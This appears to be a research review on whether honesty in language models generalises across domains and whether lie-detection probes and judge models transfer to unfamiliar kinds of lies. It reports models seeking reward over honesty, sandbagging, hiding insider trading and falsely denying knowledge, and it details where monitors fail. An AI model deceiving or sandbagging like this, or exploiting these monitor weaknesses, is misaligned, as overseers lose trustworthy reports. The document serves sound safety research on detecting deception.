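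In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more detailed framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a model has a separate trick for each kind of task and one general strategy that works on all of them. Each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy, and every successful use multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1:

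| | 100 updates on one kind of task | 10 updates on each of ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of each trick | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 |
| Growth of the general strategy | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 |
| Final weight of a trick relative to the general strategy | 1,000 | about 0.2 |

The trick still outweighs the general strategy after training on one kind of task, but after training on ten kinds, the general strategy has about five times the weight of any single trick.

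This would be good news if the general strategy were honesty, but finding out what the grader wants and supplying it also works in every environment. In another toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety in training can make such reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. A reward-seeking model would be honest wherever graders can recognise honesty and might be dishonest elsewhere. It could therefore pass honesty tests in many new subjects, as long as someone could check the answers.

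It is unsettled whether real models develop this way. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, but didn't find the effect. Confession training would be a natural place to look for the effect, because the judge needs no answer key and developers can add this training to all kinds of tasks. In the word-counting experiment, honesty and pleasing the judge led to the same confession, so the confession's accuracy can't show which one the model had learned.

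## Are human expertise and honesty tied to domains?

Psychologists have asked much the same question about people for about a century. Most human expertise is narrow because it depends on knowledge and practice that are of little use in other fields. Honesty also varies widely between situations, and researchers in a large early study of children concluded that it isn't a general trait at all. Later researchers found a modest general component by averaging over many situations.

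### Expertise outside its field

Chess is the classic example of narrow expertise. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, an intermediate player and a novice for five seconds each, then asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. The master correctly placed about 16 pieces from real middle games, the intermediate player about 8 and the novice about 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. It apparently came from having learned thousands of common patterns, each remembered as a unit, rather than from an unusually good memory in general.

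That result came from only three players, and later experiments slightly changed it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, a review of those experiments, found that strong players usually still have an advantage on random positions, but a much smaller one than on real positions. This doesn't necessarily mean that they have better memories in general, since a random position can contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

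Calibration also differs between professions. Weather forecasters were well calibrated in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977). When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Physicians did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981). Among patients with a cough whom they gave a nearly 90% chance of having pneumonia, only about 20% had it.

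Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while physicians may never learn what was wrong with a patient who doesn't return. Physicians may also lean towards high estimates because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But the forecasters and physicians were different people doing different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that any one person's calibration changes between domains.

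Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialities. Over nearly two decades, 284 experts estimated the chances of political and economic events. Specialists in a region or topic were hardly more accurate about it than experts from other fields. Expertise had no clear boundary here because it added so little to forecasting.

Results from later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that the top 2% of forecasters in one year kept their advantage in later years, on questions about many countries and topics. Some forecasting skill therefore carries over between subjects. However, all the questions were about world events that would soon have a clear outcome, so they may belong to a single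 domain if we divide domains by task.

### Judging and trusting outside a field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack expertise. One example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for many illnesses. Such experts may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. Ballantyne allows that some skills carry over, but argues that experts need good reason to think their own skills do. Success in their own field isn't a good enough reason, and it may make them overconfident.

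Other people can make the same mistake about an expert. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked participants to classify coloured shapes as "blaps" or "not blaps" and to say whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four supposed earlier participants, which were really computer programs. There was no rule for what made a shape a blap, so the only way to judge a program's skill was to keep track of how often it was right. The participants then rated each program's skill and, on further shapes, chose which of two programs to consult:

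| Agreed with the participant on politics | Right about shapes | Average rating for skill at shapes | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Participants rated a like-minded program that was guessing above a program that disagreed with them but was right 80% of the time, and they consulted the like-minded program more often. Across all ratings, a program's similarity to the participant correlated with its perceived skill at 0.37, although similarity and actual skill were uncorrelated. The results were the same in a second sample.

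Participants had little evidence for their ratings, because each saw only 20 shape answers per program and had to notice the difference between about 16 right answers and 10. The analysis also included only the 97 of 154 participants who could identify which programs shared their politics, which may have made the effect look stronger. Still, the experiment shows that people can perceive a general competence that doesn't exist, so a widespread impression that somebody is reliable about everything is weak evidence that they are.

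### Ten thousand children

For honesty, the debate began with *Studies in Deceit* (Hartshorne and May, 1928). According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, the researchers gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without any risk of being caught. They tested each kind of dishonesty in several ways. For example, children could steal money at a party, during play or in a classroom. The correlations between the measures ranged from −0.003 to 0.312.

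Hartshorne and May concluded that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation, not on a general disposition to be honest. *The Adaptive Liar* (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018) notes that individual children were reasonably consistent when the same situation came up again, and that results correlated more strongly between similar tests. For example, a child who copied answers at school would probably do so again, but might never steal.

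Philosophers later used psychological experiments to argue that most people lack broad virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains John Doris's distinction between global and local traits. People with a global trait of honesty would be honest each time they faced the same situation and also in very different situations. People with only a local trait might reliably tell the truth at work but not at home. Doris and Gilbert Harman accepted that people have local traits but argued that most lack global ones. Their main evidence was about helping others, so it applies to honesty only indirectly. A common reply is that virtue has always been thought rare, so finding that most people lack a global trait doesn't show that nobody can have one.

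The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to Hartshorne and May's reasoning in 1937. A child might lie to avoid punishment but not steal, because a generous allowance gives the child no reason to. Hartshorne and May would call this child inconsistent, although the child may be following a stable pattern. Allport also pointed out that correlations across a group compare children with one another. They are low when the children's ranking changes between tests, which can happen even if many of the children behave the same way throughout.

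### Averaging over many tests

Another reply accepts the low correlations but disputes what follows from them. A single test of honesty is a noisy measure, just as a single exam question is a noisy measure of mathematical ability. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well their average would correlate with the average of k similar tests:

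kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Take nine tests with an average correlation of 0.23, which is within the range Hartshorne and May found. The formula gives

9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73

Tests that barely predict one another can still give a fairly reliable score when combined. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) argued this in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, using Hartshorne and May's own results. When they used groups of tests instead of single ones, the correlations were often between 0.5 and 0.6.

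But a reliable average isn't a good guide to what a person will do next. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the average of k tests has a correlation of r√[k / (1 + (k − 1)r)] with a single new one. With r at 0.23, the results are:

| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
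| 50 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The last column cannot exceed √0.23, or about 0.48, however many tests we average. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right, because children may differ in how honest they are overall even if the situation matters more on any particular occasion.

The formula also can't show that the tests share a single general factor. Suppose three of the nine tests measure copying, three measure stealing and three measure lying. Tests of the same kind have a correlation of 0.92, and tests of different kinds have none. Nine of the 36 pairs are of the same kind, so the average correlation is 9 × 0.92 / 36 = 0.23, and the formula again gives 0.73. The children's average score would be reliable, but they would have three separate kinds of honesty and no general one, so the score wouldn't predict a fourth kind of dishonesty. Hartshorne and May's highest correlation was only 0.312,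 so their data can't have been this extreme, but they could have had a milder form of the same pattern.

In his reanalysis, *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Burton looked for a general factor more directly, using principal components analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between children as possible. As Garcia-Rada and colleagues report, it accounted for more than a third of the variation, and Burton took that as support for general honesty. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if six tests all had correlations of only 0.23 with one another, the first component would still account for (1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6, or about 36%, of the variation. Particular situations and chance would account for the other nearly two-thirds.

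### Honesty by area of life

Garcia-Rada and colleagues tested whether adults' dishonesty clusters by domain of life. They asked 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States how likely they would be to commit dishonest acts, such as putting false qualifications on a résumé or lying to a partner about being attracted to someone else. The students among them answered 56 questions in eight domains, including work, government, friends and religion. A statistical model that let each person's dishonesty vary by domain fitted the answers significantly better than one that gave each person a single level for all domains.

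With so many answers, even a small difference between domains could be statistically significant. The reported reliabilities give a better idea of its size. Reliability was 0.92 for all 56 questions together and between 0.66 and 0.76 for the seven questions in each domain. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.27 between questions in the same domain and 0.17 between questions in different domains. Honesty therefore seems to be partly domain-specific, with a substantial general component.

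The general part may partly be an artefact of the survey. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and Garcia-Rada and colleagues acknowledge that such habits can look like a common factor. People may also lie about how much they lie. Experiments that measure actual cheating avoid both problems. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies and confirmed that people who score higher on a personality trait called Honesty-Humility tend to cheat less. A general questionnaire about character can therefore help predict behaviour in a specific experiment.

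Character and situation can also interact. When Gibson and colleagues (2013) raised the reward for lying, some people started lying and others stayed honest, depending on how much they valued honesty for its own sake. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, also argue that the effect of personality may depend on the situation. If so, tests that offer little reason to lie will make people look more alike in honesty than they are.

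### How far the comparison with models holds

The point about averaging also applies to language models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 between tests of conduct. From that figure, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the average of 23 such tests would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of another 23. Its correlation with one new test would be only about 0.28. Weak correlations between tests therefore don't rule out a general component in models, just as they don't in children, but such a component may be of little use for predicting how a model will behave in one new domain.

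As in the example of three separate honesties, a model's high average truthfulness across many domains could come from several unrelated dispositions, just as a jointly trained probe could combine unrelated directions.

More competent people and models are not always more honest. Garcia-Rada and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and colleagues (2017) in which students with higher grades cheated more than those with lower grades. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models as training compute increased.

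The comparison is much weaker for how domains are acquired. A chess master has spent years on chess that could have gone into medicine, so human expertise is narrow partly because time is short. A model learns chess, medicine and law in the same training run, and its error rates by subject seem to depend largely on how much text covers each one. Because it has no specialism, its mistakes in a subject aren't a sign of trespassing, as mistakes outside chemistry would be for Pauling. Ballantyne's distinction between missing evidence and missing skills may still be useful, since a model can lack the facts about an obscure subject, or know all the relevant facts and fail to count them.

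Children also learn about honesty from many people over many years, while developers can train a model to be honest on some tasks and to repeat an official account on others. This can make a model's honesty change much more sharply between tasks than a person's usually does. In the organism that promoted Bird Labs, for example, a single line of the prompt determined whether its denial of a hidden goal was true. The finding that human honesty is partly general is therefore weak evidence that a particular model's honesty is too.

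Correlations between models are also harder to interpret than correlations between children. Models from one developer share training data and methods, and newer ones may do better on many tests because the developer has improved several unrelated things. That would produce a general factor across models even if no individual model had a general disposition to honesty. But researchers can copy a model, train the copy in a single domain, and compare it with the original in every other domain. Hartshorne and May could only compare different children, so they could not test as directly whether a change in one kind of honesty spreads to the others.

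## Can a lie detector built on one kind of lie be trusted to monitor others?

A lie detector that works on one kind of lie can't be trusted with another until someone has tested it on that kind. Nobody can collect examples of every lie a model might tell, so any detector will have to handle lies unlike those it was built on. In tests, detectors usually do better than chance at telling unfamiliar lies from honest statements, but they sometimes rank the lies as more truthful. The threshold for raising an alarm carries over even less well than the ranking.

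### A probe trained on unfinished facts

One of the most widely copied probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025). Like the probe that Casademunt and colleagues used on the censored Qwen models, it was trained on pairs of identical true statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers cut the last five words of each statement, so a fragment like "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" could still end truthfully or falsely (Bajwa and Poesio, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Because the probe reads only the fragment, it can't check whether the reply is true and has to detect whatever the instruction changed in the activations, which the researchers hoped was an intention to deceive.

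The probe worked surprisingly well on more complicated lies, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it reportedly caught at least 96% of lies.

Cooney and colleagues later found a mistake in how the released code set that threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores from the ordinary answers. When they instead set it to flag 1% of whole ordinary answers, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Because the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, it must have been stricter, so the original was probably flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers.

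Only the threshold was wrong, so the correction left the AUROC unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

### One probe on many kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the relevant belief is about, such as the world or the model's own knowledge.

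One of the benchmark's detectors is a linear probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, much like the Apollo probe. Al Zami and colleagues list its scores for Llama-3.3-70B, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of the lies:

| What the model does when it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself | 1.00 |
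| Answers a factual question falsely because the prompt says to | 0.95 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to do so | 0.45 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

The probe detects the first three kinds of lie extremely well but does worse than guessing on the others. A developer who had tested it only on the first three would have had no warning that it fails on the rest.

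Wording may explain much of the reversed ranking behind the score of 0.12. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. Without any information about what the model knows, a detector would have an AUROC of 0.084 if it treated every "I don't know" as honest and 0.916 if it treated every one as a lie.

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A similarly trained probe that read a middle layer scored 0.936 on the full dataset and 0.779 on these identical responses. The top 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored at least 0.733, so 0.779 is only modest evidence that the probe detects lying.

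Some of the low scores may also come from incorrect labels. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the responses in which Llama picked answers to hazardous questions. Its labels differed from 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. The second model could also be wrong, but even a perfect detector would score poorly if a third of the responses labeled as lies weren't lies.

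### Matching the probe to the lie

One response to these failures is to build a separate detector for each kind of lie instead of a universal one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), using the Apollo method, mostly on Gemma 2 9B. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. The concealment probe, for instance, was trained to distinguish a model told to conceal things from one told to be open.

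The researchers first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The figures were similar for Llama-3.3-70B (71.0% and 4.5%). These percentages depend on how widely they varied each factor, but the results suggest that the subject of the training facts matters much less than the kind of deception.

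The probes' average AUROCs across ten deception datasets were:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 overstates what an operator could expect. The researchers chose the best of many probes for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, so the gain is partly luck. About a third of the total gain came from one dataset, in which models are under pressure to deny known facts. The original probe scored 0.374 there and the best one scored 0.697. Reversing the original probe's sign in hindsight would have raised its score to 0.626, so most of that gain was available without a specialised probe.

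Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether people could choose the right probe in advance. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types and applied every probe to all of them. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only eight. They had more success choosing the probe that performed best on half of a dataset, which also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So an operator can often choose a better probe by using labelled examples of the relevant lies, which are a more reliable guide than the name of the type.

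Many of these probes also weren't very specialised. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types of deception gave strongly correlated scores, which suggests that they share a direction. This fits a mixture of general and specific components better than 16 separate kinds of deception.

### Looking for a direction that transfers

Another approach is to keep a single detector but prevent it from learning the quirks of its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars tried this by limiting which directions the probe could use. Their training data was role-playing lies told by Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then trained probes on small subsets of those directions.

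To see how well a probe could do on the new domain, they added components one at a time, using labelled examples from that domain to choose the ones that helped most. A probe limited to between 8 and 15 components did nearly as well as one trained directly on the new domain, although its weights were learned only from role-playing lies. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked in both domains, but the ordinary probe used a different one.

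An operator facing an unfamiliar lie wouldn't have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, describe the difference, and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components gave these AUROCs:

| Test | Ordinary probe | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with labels |
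|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the first test but 25% on the second. A score of 0.662 is still poor, and these results come from one small model and one training set. The method may help most when the new lie resembles the old one closely enough for a written description to cover both.

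Al Zami and colleagues built a lie detector without any labelled lies. They had each model play honest characters, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. The detector is the direction from the model's average activation when playing honest characters to its average when playing deceptive ones. An earlier version by Mahadik and Skapars worked in smaller models. Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters, including some who deny knowing things they know.

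On Llama-3.3-70B, this persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on other datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset at a time. But a probe trained on several datasets together did almost as well when Al Zami and colleagues left out the difficult dataset on denied knowledge. It scored 0.915 on datasets absent from its training, and the persona direction scored 0.917. The persona direction's advantage on the denied-knowledge dataset seems to come from the wording of denials, and the researchers had designed the new characters after seeing the earlier version fail on that dataset.

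The persona direction also failed on Qwen2.5-72B, averaging 0.453 compared with 0.559 for ordinary probes. In a second attempt, Qwen stayed in character far more often, but the direction still scored only 0.469, so poor role-playing alone doesn't explain the failure.

### When does varied training help?

The pooled probe's success suggests training lie detectors on as many kinds of lie as possible. Earlier results from Liu and colleagues and from *Telling FIBS* suggest the same.

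But more varied training instructions don't always help. Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on 31 models lying for many different reasons. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect differed even between similar models: accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

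Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reported a clearer failure in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which models lied, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Training on half the types of lie raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. The AUROC on the other half was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help.

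Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw pictures with text characters also worked on deliberate chess mistakes, perhaps because both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, where the probes discussed earlier also often failed.

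These findings may be compatible. Al Zami and colleagues held out one dataset at a time, so the training data probably still included a similar one, while Hopkins and colleagues held out half of all types. Fine-tuning a whole model also gives it more ways to memorise surface features than fitting a linear probe does. If so, varied training helps most when it includes examples similar to the lies the detector will be used on, which an operator can only partly know beforehand.

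The labels are a problem here too. When a second model reviewed the possible lies in Hopkins and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many cases of apparent sycophancy were answers that might have changed by chance, so a detector trained on the original labels could have learned to recognise agreement instead of lying.

### Reading the conversation as well

A lie detector can use a model's activations, or it can be another language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the answer is a lie. The second kind can also use its own knowledge to check the facts. In July 2026, researchers compared the two approaches in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a contest to detect lies by language models.

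EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, used a judge with only 9 billion parameters. The judge answered the user's question without access to the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and checked whether any was false or misleading. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on the public test sets. Adding the suspect model's own assessment of its reply, and occasionally a probe, raised the average to 0.945.

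Probes alone were less dependable. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested tended to score lies as more truthful than honest statements on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The judge works best on claims it can check. In Liars' Bench, a judge was the strongest detector overall but couldn't identify false denials of knowledge, because it couldn't tell from the text what the model knew.

Even the combined methods scored lower on new lies than on the public data. The top score on the public data was about 0.97, but Al Zami and colleagues calculated that the best entry averaged 0.868 on eight of the ten hidden datasets. No entry that used the models' internals scored above 0.610 on lies told in the social deduction game *Blood on the Clocktower*. On the same eight datasets, the persona direction averaged 0.705, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784. These averages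 are a useful check on the persona direction's lead on Liars' Bench, because Al Zami and colleagues had used that benchmark while developing the direction.

### Good ranking, few lies caught

Even a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can produce many more false alarms than detections in monitoring, because lies are probably rare in ordinary use. Al Zami and colleagues measured the share of lies their detectors caught when each threshold was set to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers. Across six detectors and four models, the best result was 47%, for the persona direction on Llama. On Qwen, no detector caught more than 3%.

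Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, and its operator uses a detector with that best result. The detector catches 47 lies. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, or 999. The share of alarms that are lies, known as precision, is

47 / (47 + 999) ≈ 4.5%

A reviewer would have to read about 22 flagged answers to find each lie, and the detector would miss 53 lies. It may still be worth using. A random sample of 1,046 answers would contain only about one lie, so a reviewer would find roughly 45 times as many lies by reading the same number of flagged answers. But a flag is very weak grounds for accusing the model of lying in any particular case.

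Now suppose the operator applies the same threshold in a new domain, where it flags 10% of honest answers. This produces 9,990 false alarms. If the detector still catches 47% of lies, its precision falls to 47 / 10,037, or about 0.5%, and the reviewer has to read more than 200 flagged answers, on average, to find one lie.

This can happen without any decline in ranking. Suppose that honest answers have bell-shaped scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If lies have the same spread and an average of 2.25, the detector catches 47% of them and has an AUROC of 0.94. Then suppose that something about the new domain, such as longer answers or a more formal tone, adds about 1.04 to every score:

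| | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1% | 10% |
| Lies caught | 47% | 83% |
| Precision, with 1 lie in 1,000 answers | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The detector now catches more lies, so a test that counted only detections would show an improvement. If scores shifted down instead, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but might catch almost nothing. This is roughly what happened to the probe that ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well but caught none of them.

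In real tests, too, a threshold set on one kind of data can give a different error rate on another. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the detectors of Al Zami and colleagues flagged between 3% and 23% of honest answers in Liars' Bench. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) took detectors trained on the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues and tested them on another dataset. They worked reasonably well on Llama models, but on Qwen models a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses.

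The same thing happens to detectors for related problems. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that check whether text breaks a written rule, in areas such as healthcare privacy and finance. A direction built from several datasets still ranked cases in new datasets better than chance, but thresholds carried over from other domains could produce false-alarm rates of 77 to 94%. The researchers recommend reusing the direction but setting a new threshold for each domain.

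### Guarantees and where they stop

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee. In a simple version, an operator runs the detector on 99 honest answers and raises an alarm only if a new answer scores higher than all of them. If the new answer is honest and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of coming first and causing a false alarm, however the scores are distributed.

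That 1% is an average, and an unlucky set of 99 answers could produce a threshold that is too low. Using more answers makes this less likely. The threshold flags more than 1% of honest answers only if every calibration answer falls outside the top 1% of honest scores. With n answers, the chance of this is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 honest answers are enough for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

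The guarantee assumes that the new answers come from the same source, but the source changes in a new domain. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) measured the effect with models that control robots. It used a method called Learn-then-Test to set limits on a probe's false-alarm rate, with 90% confidence. The limit held in every run that the method certified on familiar tasks, but in only 40 to 86% of runs on unfamiliar tasks, depending on the limit. The guarantee depends on the same assumption here, although predicting a robot's failures isn't the same as detecting lies.

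Some methods correct for a known change in the mixture of subjects. Suppose 90% of the calibration answers are about trivia and 10% about medicine, but users ask about the two equally often. Counting each trivia answer as 5/9 of an answer and each medical one as five gives the two groups equal weight. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar by giving more weight to calibration prompts whose meaning is closer to the new ones. On a test of academic subjects, its guarantees held up better than the standard method's. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which domain a prompt belongs to, and got more consistent results than the standard method in detecting hallucinations.

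Reweighting can't help with a domain that is missing from the calibration data. If the data include no legal answers, reweighting the other answers can't show how the detector scores honest legal ones. A guarantee can also fail when the subject stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing a model's temperature, or storing its parameters with less precision, could make the results less reliable than tests with the original settings had suggested.

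### Using a detector carefully

Before relying on a detector, an operator should decide which lies matter most. A hospital might care mainly about invented medical facts, while a developer testing a new model might care more about hidden goals. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing detectors for those threats and testing them on scenarios that match them.

The operator should then test each domain separately, because an average can hide a high false-alarm rate in one domain. Suppose that 95% of a model's answers are about cooking, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 5% are about law, with a rate of 10.5%. The overall rate is 1%, as intended, but more than half of the false alarms concern law. It also helps to include honest answers that resemble lies, such as sincere admissions of ignorance, since the detector may have learned to recognize wording rather than dishonesty.

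Resetting the threshold for a new domain can take fairly little work. If lies are as rare as one in a thousand, a random sample of 299 answers will usually contain none, so the operator can treat them all as honest without labelling them. An occasional lie in the sample would tend to raise the threshold, causing fewer false alarms but more missed lies. The operator should reset the threshold whenever the model or its settings change.

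Measuring how many lies the detector catches is much harder, since it requires known lies from the new domain. Recalibration also can't fix a bad ranking. If the detector ranks lies below honest answers in the new domain, a new threshold will restore the intended false-alarm rate, but the detector will miss nearly all the lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset instead of on ordinary chat, average balanced accuracy changed by only a few hundredths.

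In domains where nobody has tested the detector, reporting no verdict is safer than treating the lack of a warning as a sign of honesty. A person or another check can then review those answers. But abstaining can also exclude correct answers, and the cautious method of Azizian and colleagues rejected most of them. Abstaining also depends on recognizing that a conversation belongs to a new domain. That may be easy when the subject changes, but a sycophantic answer about chemistry looks much like any other answer about chemistry, and truth probes that work on plain statements may barely detect it.

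Finally, an operator can combine detectors that fail in different ways. In the example with 1,046 alarms, suppose a judge model reviews every flagged answer, keeping the alarm for 80% of the lies and wrongly keeping it for 10% of the honest answers. About 38 lies and 100 honest answers remain flagged, so precision rises from 4.5% to 27%. This assumes that the judge errs as often on flagged answers as on others. If both detectors react to the same evasive tone, the judge will confirm many of the probe's mistakes. The judge also can't catch the 53 lies that the probe missed, because it reviews only flagged answers. To catch more of them, the operator could raise an alarm when either detector does, but this would also produce more false alarms.
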